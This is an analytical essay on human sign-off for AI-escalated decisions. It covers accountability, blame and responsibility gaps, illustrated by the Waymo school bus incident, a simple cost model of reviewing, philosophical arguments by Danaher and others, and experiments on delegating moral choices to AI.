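# Human sign-off on AI-escalated decisions and the wish to hand them to algorithms

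## What a sign-off asks of the person who gives it

Human sign-off is a recorded approval by an identifiable person that a decision needs before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals and engineering firms used it long before artificial intelligence. With AI, it mostly applies to escalated decisions, which an AI system passes to a person instead of completing itself. Lawmakers increasingly rely on this kind of human oversight. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin cites the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California proposal for human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure.

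The reasoning behind such rules is old. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, quotes a line that IBM traces to a 1979 training manual, which says a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. But if nobody can hold a machine to account, a person who dreads the consequences of deciding has a reason to let the machine decide, or to sign whatever it proposes. Whether people do this is an empirical question. It is easily confused with whether they get tired of approving things and whether they think the machine decides better than they do.

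### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus showing those signals. Three other cars then passed it. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent, a worker who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but there was no crash.

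This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The board could determine what was asked, what the reply was and where it came from. It has not named the agent, and the report gives no probable cause.

Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year before the company recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence, whether a slow connection had delivered stale information, and why the car followed unsafe guidance at all. (The licensing gap the office found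 concerned Waymo's overseas agents, so it probably does not explain a mistake made in Michigan.) Then in November the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agent is therefore one possible cause, along with the network connection and the software.

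The agent's "No" answered a factual question and was not a sign-off in the strict sense, since Waymo told the senator's office that its driving system can reject such suggestions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine does its part and then hands over to the person, whose answer is the output. In involved interaction, work passes back and forth between them. The paper's example is a route planner, which can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver in the planning from the start. A plain approve-or-block sign-off is trivial monitoring. The agent in Austin had somewhat more influence than that, because the software went on computing with the answer, but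 the agent could still answer only yes or no.

### Answerability, blame and liability

If the inquiry reaches the agent, someone may ask what was on the screen and why the answer was "No". Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision when asked. Blame is disapproval or informal punishment by others after a bad outcome, such as coldness from a manager, a hostile headline or a lost promotion. Liability is legal exposure to penalties or damages.

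The public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* defines accountability mainly as answerability and treats questioning as a precondition for it. The public record from Austin is thin by that standard, because it contains the agent's one-word reply but not what the agent saw.

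One of these burdens can apply without the others. An agent whose video feed had frozen would still have to answer for the reply, but their explanation might settle the matter. A company can be liable when nobody blames any particular employee. The forum may judge how the person decided, which is process accountability, or how things turned out, which is outcome accountability. A careful agent with poor video is judged well under process accountability and badly under outcome accountability.

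"Leaving it to the machine" can mean either delegation or deference. Delegation hands over the choice. The decision about the bus would have been delegated if Waymo's software had made it without sending a prompt. Deference keeps the formal decision with the person, who then follows the machine's recommendation, while an override departs from it. A person who defers may be hoping for cover, the reduction in blame they expect from following a recommendation. A rule that requires a signature blocks delegation but does much less to prevent deference, because an unread approval can leave exactly the same record as a careful one.

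### The claim, link by link

The claim under test is that the burden of signing itself makes people prefer to leave the decision to a machine. This is true only if four conditions hold.

1. Sign-off raises the personal cost of deciding. This fails if named approvers face no more questioning, blame or legal risk than people whose names nobody records.
2. People notice that cost when they decide. This fails if approvers expect the same consequences, and behave the same way, whether or not they know that their name will stay on the decision.
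3. A machine would lower the cost. This fails if observers blame people just as much for following a machine, or for delegating to one, as for deciding alone.
4. For that reason, people hand over the decision or sign without review. This fails if people who expect less blame with a machine keep the decision anyway, or if they hand it over just as readily when no blame is at stake.

An obvious obstacle to the last step is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. Someone might see that the algorithm would shield them from blame and still not want it involved in the decision.

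### Why an approver might expect the blame

The best-known argument for the opening step comes from aviation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the person. This is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

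Her main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs those readings, so it disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back, which raised the nose, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

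French investigators described a chain of causes that included the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, training and the crew's responses. American news coverage led with the pilots. Elish cites a CNN report that mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

A US federal rule also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. According to *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), certification standards treat an autopilot as sound if it leaves the pilot a set time to correct a malfunction: three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported those figures. Certification does not cover the handover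 between machine and pilot, so if the handover fails, the autopilot still counts as sound and the failure is attributed to the pilot.

The lawsuits that Elish and Hwang collected complicate this a little. In *Klein v. United States*, a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot and for misusing other instruments. The ruling suggests that using automation can protect a pilot from blame. But a pilot who acts on faulty information from an autopilot is normally held responsible too. Manufacturers rarely lose, although an appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft over an autopilot malfunction.

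Elish draws on a handful of accidents, with a focus on American coverage, and she says she is studying cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In her counterexample, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The public heard about those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. So the operator does not always take the blame, and the risk of it seems greatest in the first days after a well-publicised accident. Her material makes it plausible that operators are harmed by being blamed, but it doesn't cover whether pilots wanted to give up their decisions.

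Software companies now provide possible cases too. A December outage at Amazon Web Services followed changes by Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Fortune (2026). Amazon told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Fortune (2026) also reported that in March 2026, after an outage on Amazon's shopping site, a senior vice president proposed that more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes that AI caused the trouble, though an internal document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the phrase. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the Kiro engineer deserved the blame. Either way, the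 remedy was more human approval, which gives more people something to lose if a change goes wrong.

### Other reasons to sign without reading

A quick signature is weak evidence of a wish to escape blame, because it can have several other causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and away from a clearly marked safe one. People escaping a fire are presumably not thinking about who will be blamed for the route they take. If so, people can rely too much on a machine without wanting to escape blame.

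Attention also fades during passive monitoring, which psychologists call vigilance decrement. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, whose pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. Approval fatigue is the related decline in attention as a person handles many approval requests. Workload is a separate problem, since even a fresh and willing reviewer can have too little time. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is more than 40 cars for each agent, but outsiders cannot work out the load because all seven companies that the senator's office questioned refused to disclose how often their agents step in.

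A reviewer may also defer because they believe the machine is better. That belief may be correct, and deferring because of it is a use of judgement, at least until the machine meets a case it handles badly. Chiodo and colleagues list automation bias, fatigue, overload and a lack of courage among the ways the human part of a system fails. They think a person who can only say proceed or halt is especially prone to these failures.

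A high approval rate fits all of these explanations, so telling them apart requires comparing approval rates under different conditions. If reviewers are tired, approvals should rise along a queue of requests and fall after a break, regardless of whose name is on the form. If workload is the cause, extra time should lower the rate. If reviewers trust the machine, they should approve less often after seeing its mistakes. If they want to escape blame, the rate should depend on who learns about the decision and what those people think of someone who followed the machine.

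### A small model of the choice

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that reviewing a decision properly takes effort *e* = 10, and that the reviewer still gets it wrong with probability *p* = 2%. An error brings blame *B* = 1,000, in the same units as effort. If nobody reviews the decision, the error rate is *q* = 4%.

Reviewing then has an expected loss of *e* + *pB*. Signing unread takes no effort and has an expected loss of *qfB*, where *f* is the share of the blame that remains when the person has followed the machine. Full delegation has an expected loss of *qdB*, where *d* is the share that remains when the person has handed over the choice. In this example, *f* = 1, so following the machine does not reduce the blame, and *d* = 0.3.

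| Choice | Expected cost | With *B* = 1,000 | With *B* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, then decide | *e* + *pB* | 30 | 50 |
| Sign unread | *qfB* | 40 | 80 |
| Delegate fully | *qdB* | 12 | 24 |

Doubling the blame makes this person a more careful reviewer, as advocates of accountability hope. The advantage of review over unread signing rises from 10 to 30. But the advantage of delegation over review also rises, from 18 to 26, so the person is keener to delegate. As long as the rules forbid delegation, the organisation sees the more careful reviewing but not the stronger wish to delegate.

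That result assumes *f* = 1. The burden of reviewing minus the burden of signing unread is *e* + (*p* − *qf*)*B*, so more blame favours review only if *f* is above *p*/*q*, which is one half here. Suppose following the machine removes 60% of the blame, so that *f* = 0.4. The burden is then 16 for signing unread and 30 for review, and doubling the blame raises these to 32 and 50. The difference grows from 14 to 18, so more blame makes careless signing more attractive. The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that review halves the error rate. If review caught nine errors in ten, following the machine would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the blame before extra blame favoured signing unread.

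The rival explanations involve other terms. For a tired reviewer whose *e* has risen to 25, effort and expected blame total 45 for review and 40 for signing unread, even with no cover. A reviewer who believes that the machine alone errs only 2% of the time expects a total of 30 for review and 20 for signing unread. Both will sign without reading, but neither is using the machine as cover. Raising *B* is also a poor test of motive. A reviewer who believes that the machine alone errs only 1% of the time, less often than their own reviews do, expects a total of 30 for review and 10 for signing unread. Doubling *B* raises these totals to 50 and 20, so the gap widens even though following the machine gives this reviewer no cover. A cleaner experiment would change *f* or *d*, the blame that remains after following or delegating, and keep effort and error rates constant.

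The person in this model minds only effort and blame, which is unfair to most reviewers. Suppose the harm from each error also adds 1,000 to their burden, whoever made the decision. On average, that adds 20 to the burden of review and 40 to the burden of delegation. With *B* at 1,000, the total is 50 for review and 52 for delegation, so this reviewer would narrowly prefer to keep the decision. With *B* at 2,000, the totals are 70 and 64, and they would prefer to delegate it.

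## Arguments over letting a machine carry a hard choice

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who would rather leave a decision to a machine is avoiding a duty or declining a burden that nobody should have to bear. They also disagree about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for the result once a machine has made the choice.

### When there seems to be nobody to blame

An employee who blames the computer for a wrong bill may be right about the cause and still be shielding the people who built or chose the software. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) counted blaming the computer, as if it were a moral actor, among four barriers to accountability. The other three are that responsibility is hard to assign when many people contribute to a result, that developers can dismiss errors as bugs found in all software, and that firms can own software without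 accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies these barriers to machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places Nissenbaum among the writers who treat answerability as a crucial part of responsibility. On that view, scapegoating a computer does harm even when nobody deserves punishment, because it stops people from questioning those who could explain what happened.

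Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do, whereas scapegoating implies that the blame belongs to someone else. He says fair blame requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows how to use a candle, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody had enough control over the lift to take responsibility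 for the delay, and he thinks society will not give up such machines.

Matthias considers human sign-off for a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, but dismisses it in a footnote as "the trivial solution". An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program was for places that had no expert. This objection has little force against escalated decisions, where a person is available by design. A stronger objection is his claim that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. In those conditions, the person who signs does not have the control that would make it fair to blame them.

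Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that learning machines did not create this problem, because bureaucracies and companies can also leave people with nobody to blame. They discuss Simpson and Müller, who find some such gaps tolerable and compare AI failures with the collapse of a bridge whose builders had taken every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable precautions for a bridge are, whereas lawyers are still arguing over the equivalent for AI.

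### Danaher's case for relief

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some of these gaps. His argument begins with tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor has two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, but only enough resources to save one. Whichever patient the doctor saves, the duty to the other remains unmet.

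Two familiar arguments deny that such dilemmas exist. One is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to save both patients when nobody can. The other is that a careful count of the consequences, perhaps in years of healthy life, will show that one duty outweighs the other. Danaher answers with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. When two beliefs conflict, a person who learns the truth drops the false one, so a man who learns from the calendar that he married on a Saturday stops believing it was a Friday. But a desire can persist after he has acted on a conflicting one. If he spends the summer in Aruba instead of taking a fellowship in New York, he may go on wishing that he had gone to New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire, and that the doctor would still feel, after deciding, that he or she had failed the other patient. Danaher also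 follows the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who thinks such conflicts are common because human values do not reduce to a single scale and one person cannot replace another.

He adds that even if this is wrong, choices that merely seem tragic still weigh on people. This explains why the doctor suffers, but it does not show that nobody should answer for the choice. If one option really was better, a doctor who took the other made a mistake, even if an excusable one.

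Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that there is no conflict, which keeps them cheerful and able to act but depends on ignoring the truth. They can make the choice and live with it, which develops their moral judgement but exposes them to guilt, and to blame from anyone who would have chosen differently. Or they can delegate the choice. In an example based on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field fairly go to an arbitrator. An arbitrator who told them to divide it fairly would be useless, because that would hand the moral problem back to them.

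Delegating a hard choice to another person moves the burden without removing it. Danaher gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who review traumatic material so that other people don't have to. The example is imperfect, because much of their distress presumably comes from what they see, not from having to choose. Current machines do not suffer, so delegating to a machine could spare everyone. But this works only if people accept beforehand that the choice is not theirs to make, and no one traces responsibility back to them afterwards.

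Sign-off fits badly with this proposal. A reviewer who signs whatever the machine recommends has deferred to it without delegating the decision, so the burden that Danaher wants to lift stays with them. Escalation can even reverse his proposal. A system that completes the routine cases and passes the agonising ones to a person does what the useless arbitrator did to the farmers. Danaher's argument supports dropping the signature requirement for some decisions, but it does not support signing without reading.

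He also limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. People who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral judgements themselves. He cites research on automation bias as evidence that delegation is attractive, but he describes this bias as people saving mental effort, which is different from wanting to escape responsibility. Whether people hand over hard choices more often than easy ones is a question for experiments.

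Mainz, Munch and Bjerring defend responsibility gaps without relying on tragedy or distress. They argue that it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, and that this is one reason to prefer automated decisions, especially where the risk of wrongdoing is high. Their argument would cover far more escalated decisions than Danaher's, including many with a clear right answer, but it is easier to outweigh because they offer only one consideration among others. Danaher received a favourable review in the review journal Jotwell. The reviewer, who had previously argued for closing accountability gaps in cyberoperations and autonomous weapons, credits him with challenging an assumption that other writers had not questioned.

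### Whether other people would grant the relief

Suppose a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget and the result is bad. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whose argument Danaher sets out, thinks they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to delegate the decision. Danaher gives three replies. A decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is painful, as with the farmers who go to an arbitrator. Critics who appreciate how hard the choice was should be slower to blame the managers. And nobody should hold the managers responsible for a tragic outcome, whether or not they used a machine.

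That last reply may make the machine unnecessary, because if nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, people could stop blaming the doctors and managers who make one. Danaher answers that habits of guilt and blame are hard to change, but that machines might be disruptive enough to break them.

Danaher had given a reason for doubt six years earlier, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. When an agent causes harm, he argued, people look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots take on more activities, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But a robot lacks the mental capacities needed to be culpable, and its makers may not have intended or recklessly risked what it learned to do, so people will find no proper target for retribution. He thought compensation would be easier to arrange, through insurance funds or through strict liability,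 which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless.

The psychological premise rests on experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and on work by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people base punishment more on blameworthiness than on deterrence. A strict believer in retribution could answer that nothing is missing, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher grants this, but still expects people to look for scapegoats and lose confidence in the law. He considers making company executives answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. An uncomfortable precedent is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' war crimes although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A reviewer who signs for a system they cannot inspect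 is in a similar position, with much less at stake.

The first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in March 2018, suggests that the search for a culprit can end with the human operator. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her and warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, was held criminally and civilly liable. This was not a pure case of scapegoating, because the operator had been inattentive. But Uber's system and its safety culture had also failed, and the operator was the easiest to blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

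Danaher's two papers are compatible. In the earlier one he predicts that people will want someone to punish, and in the later one he argues that they shouldn't want this after a tragic choice. He also suggested in the earlier paper that the gap would make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. Together, though, the papers imply that a hospital cannot relieve its doctors of blame merely by announcing that a machine will choose, because patients, journalists and courts would also have to accept the arrangement.

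### One bed and two patients

A person relieved of blame for a decision would still have a duty to explain it. Matthias defines a responsible person as one who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or whom others may rightly resent, censure or praise. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the current debate repeats an old dispute over how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

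In an invented case, a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients. The bed would raise the older patient's chance of survival from 20% to 60%, and the younger patient's from 55% to 90%. If they survive, the older patient can expect eight more years of life and the younger patient 30. A rule that saves the most lives favours the older patient, whose chance rises by 40 points, against 35 for the younger one. A rule that saves the most years favours the younger patient, who gains an average of 10.5 years, against 3.2 for the older one. The hospital's system works out the figures and escalates the decision to the consultant on duty, who has to sign.

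Danaher thinks this asks too much of the consultant. More medical knowledge would not settle whether to count lives or years of life, and one family will feel wronged either way. The hospital could debate the rule in advance and let the system apply it without a signature. It could also draw lots, which Danaher accepts when claims are finely balanced. When claims differ in many ways, he thinks people will want some weighing of reasons, which a machine can do.

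Santoni de Sio and Mecacci were not replying to Danaher's 2022 paper, which came later, but the four responsibility gaps they describe show what the hospital might lose. The examples here apply their categories to the decision about the bed.

| Gap | What is missing | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | The system misjudged a patient in a way that nobody could have foreseen |
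| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | The consultant cannot tell a family why the other patient got the bed |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its decisions to the public | The supplier will not disclose how the system ranks patients |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Staff no longer think that checking the figures is their job |

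Danaher's argument mainly concerns active responsibility, because he wants people to stop regarding a tragic choice as theirs to make. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see a weaker sense of duty as a danger. Both sides accept some gaps in culpability, but they disagree about explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that answering "why" questions helps people make sense of their own actions, builds trust and makes them more careful. They worry about a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot explain it to the patient. Danaher thinks an opaque system can be preferable for tragic choices.

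Danaher arrives at this while answering an objection from the debate over criminal risk scores, that programming a machine increases the burden by making painful trade-offs explicit. Suppose a score flags 80% of future reoffenders in each of two groups of 100 people, and 80% of those it flags in each group do reoffend. The first group contains 50 future reoffenders and the second 20. The score then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). The groups are equal on the first two measures and very unequal on the third. A judge can leave such a conflict vague, but a programmer has to decide which measure to favour. Danaher concedes that some systems will increase the burden this way, but replies that designers can build others that combine the considerations without showing the weight given to each.

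That reply is harder to defend in the hospital case. Suppose the older patient's 60% chance of survival was based on another patient's blood test, and the correct figure is 30%. The bed would then raise the older patient's chance by only 10 points and add 0.8 years of life on average. Both rules would favour the younger patient, so the apparent conflict between them came from a data error. The families cannot tell a tragic choice from a clerical error unless somebody can show them how the system reached its answer. Danaher's relief is for people who faced a real dilemma, and an opaque system makes it hard to identify them.

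A person may also learn something the system cannot take in, for instance that a nearby hospital will have a free bed within the hour, which would remove the dilemma. The Blog of the APA (2023) makes the general point that new information of a different sort cannot enter a computerised decision. That is less true of today's language models, which can read a note from a nurse, but it still applies to a triage score with fixed inputs.

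Requiring the consultant's signature also does not guarantee that the hospital can explain the decision to the family. Chiodo and colleagues find that approval at the end of a process makes it easy to assign responsibility but reveals little about how the machine reached its output. If people and machines work through a decision together, more of the reasoning is visible, but it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure.

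In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system rather than the person whose life the decision affects. Ji wants institutions to acknowledge and repair people's loss of alternatives when an AI-guided decision fails. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for unexpected harm, which would pay a family without blaming anyone but would not tell them what happened.

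Someone other than the consultant could answer for the decision. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that a large company's software is easier to hold to account than people are, because problems are easier to identify, the company is easier to pressure and the program is easier to change. A hospital could correct a bad rule for every future patient at once. It could also divide the burden, so that the consultant signs only for the accuracy of the medical facts and the hospital's leadership defends the choice between lives and years. Nobody would then have to accept blame for the loss that remained after both had done their work properly. This would preserve much of the relief Danaher wants but give up the opacity.

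### Whether relief makes people careless

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more easily people can avoid blame for wrong behaviour, the less incentive they have to prevent it. They predict less attention, less skill and lower safety standards, but they did not measure these effects, which would also depend on what else motivates the reviewer.

In the earlier model, a check takes the reviewer 10 units of effort and halves a 4% risk of error. If they care only about effort and blame, and following the machine doesn't shield them from blame, they will check only when an error would bring more than 500 units of blame. Above that level, the two-point reduction in risk saves them more than 10 units on average. Without blame, they stop checking. But if the harm itself also weighs on them, at 1,000 units per error, they keep checking even without blame, because their average burden is 30 units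 if they check and 40 if they sign unread.

An amnesty from blame therefore need not make a conscientious reviewer careless. Danaher goes further and hopes to lift the guilt and regret as well. If the harm no longer weighs on the reviewer, the only thing left to consider is the effort of checking, and signing unread always takes less effort. Danaher would have to reply that extra care cannot prevent the loss in a truly tragic choice. That is true of the choice between lives and years, but not of the blood test, where ten minutes' work could have shown that there was no dilemma. Relief is therefore safest when it covers the moral loss but leaves people answerable for the checking.

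### Tragic, or only risky for the signer

As a rough test, a decision is risky rather than tragic if the right answer would be plain to a reviewer who knew exactly what would follow from each option. The remote agent in Austin would have had no dilemma with a clear view of the school bus, because the bus had its signals on. An engineer who approves a software change is unsure whether it will break something, but rarely faces a conflict between duties. A doctor who signs off a scan needs to know whether the shadow is a tumour. These people may dread signing as much as the consultant with one bed does, but they dread being wrong. Better information, more time or a fairer employer would help them more than a philosophical defence of responsibility gaps.

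Another useful test is to imagine that nobody will ever find out who signed. The consultant would still regret what happened to the patient. An approver who would stop worrying if they were anonymous was worried about blame or liability.

Many decisions combine the two. A refusal of welfare benefits may depend on a factual question about someone's income, but the income threshold reflects a political choice between claimants. The risk score also combines them. Better prediction would reduce the conflict between its measures of fairness, but no score predicts perfectly, so someone still has to choose among those measures. In both examples the tragic part lies mostly in the rule, which the official who receives the escalated case did not write. That official usually faces the risk of getting the facts wrong and the distress of telling someone the result.

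Officials and companies would also have an incentive to call ordinary decisions tragic. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for using a technology to act and letting it stop others from demanding an account of bad results. In one of their examples, which Danaher discusses, Facebook's system enabled antisemitic advertising and the company pointed to the complexity of its algorithm. Danaher replies that a truly tragic choice involves no wrongdoing to launder, and that institutions should openly examine whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. At the hospital, they would have to examine the bed shortage too. The consultant cannot create a second bed that night, but the managers who set the number of beds may have had a choice, and they have the most to gain from describing the outcome as nobody's fault.

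## Experiments on handing a moral choice to an AI

Danaher assumes that people find hard moral choices painful and would welcome handing them to a machine. But research on algorithm aversion mostly suggests that people do not want machines to make moral decisions at all. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a moral choice and the option of handing it off. Most kept it, but participants were clearly more willing to hand it to an AI than to another person.

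### Two charities and a button

The choice was between two donations. The default, $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, would buy a mosquito net for one child. The alternative, $7 to Helen Keller International, would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both programmes reduce the risk of death among children under five, and participants learned that the charity evaluator GiveWell rates them among the best places to donate. Participants' own pay did not depend on the choice. When the donations were real, the researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

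The design borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. Here, doing nothing helped one child and stepping in helped seven. In the American sample, 65% of those who made a real choice themselves picked the nets. In an earlier sample, mostly students in Karlsruhe, a majority favoured the vitamins, though some of those who preferred the nets said that malaria was deadlier or that a net lasts.

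Before choosing, participants could press a button to delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. They learned nothing about how their delegate would decide, and anyone who delegated would never find out which charity got the money. The AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, but participants did not know this.

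The first experiment involved 800 people, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Of the 400 who could delegate to the AI, 68 did so (17%), compared with 27 of the 400 who could delegate to a person (6.75%). Hüholt and Szech had expected more delegation when the outcome looked like a loss, so they asked half of the students which of two donation vouchers to destroy. This made no significant difference.

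In a repeat of the experiment with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. The samples were representative by age and gender. The gap was similar in both countries, so it does not come only from technically minded students.

Politeness does not explain why fewer participants delegated to a person than to the AI. Hüholt and Szech tested whether participants wanted to spare a stranger a difficult choice by telling some of another 592 Americans that the other person had already decided and would not have to do anything. Of these, 11.6% delegated, compared with 11% of those who were not told this and 18.6% of those who could delegate to the AI. The test also replicated the main result, although the same researchers ran it.

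### Real and hypothetical donations

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more often when the decision has real consequences. To test this, the larger experiment used a real donation for some participants and a hypothetical one for others.

| Delegate | Hypothetical donation | Real donation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% | +3.8 points |
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% | −4.7 points |

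Hüholt and Szech predicted that delegation to the AI would rise, but not that delegation to a person would fall. The gap between the two widened from 5.3 to 13.8 points, and slightly more than half of that increase came from people's growing reluctance to delegate to a person. Hüholt and Szech suggest that handing a moral choice to a random stranger is hard to justify because the stranger is no better qualified. People may feel that if a human has to decide, they should do it themselves. An AI can seem like a different way of deciding, so using one looks less like evasion.

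The paper also reports that delegation to AI was 40% less likely when the donation was hypothetical. This figure is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds ratios, comparing the change in delegation to the AI with the opposite change in delegation to a human. The rate of delegation to the AI was only about 13% lower, at 25.9% when the donation was hypothetical and 29.7% when it was real.

Participants with a hypothetical donation only had to say whether they would delegate, not pick a charity. Those with a real donation who kept the decision then had 20 seconds to pick one. In the earlier model's terms, a real donation therefore raised both the harm at stake and the effort of deciding. The added effort could account for some of the 3.8-point rise in delegation to the AI, but it cannot explain why fewer people delegated to a person.

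### Relief or a better decision

The students explained in their own words why they had delegated, and some gave more than one reason. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Reason | Delegated to the AI (68 people) | Delegated to a person (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| The choice was difficult, or they had no clear preference | 22 | 14 |
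| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |
| They had too little information | 7 | 5 |

Of the students who delegated the choice to an AI, 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. But 400 students had each option, and almost the same number in each group gave this reason. The percentage was lower for the AI because it attracted 41 more delegators. The biggest difference between the groups was in how many expected the AI or person to decide better. Taken at face value, this points more to trust in the AI than to escape from responsibility as the reason more students chose it.

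Hüholt and Szech suspect that the trust is partly an excuse. In the larger experiment, all participants, including those who could delegate only to a person, rated AI's ability to make moral decisions on a five-point scale. Among those with a human delegate, the average rating was 2.47 whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Among those with an AI delegate, it was 2.63 for a hypothetical donation and 2.81 for a real one. Participants in the real condition even rated AI slightly more capable of feelings such as compassion and guilt.

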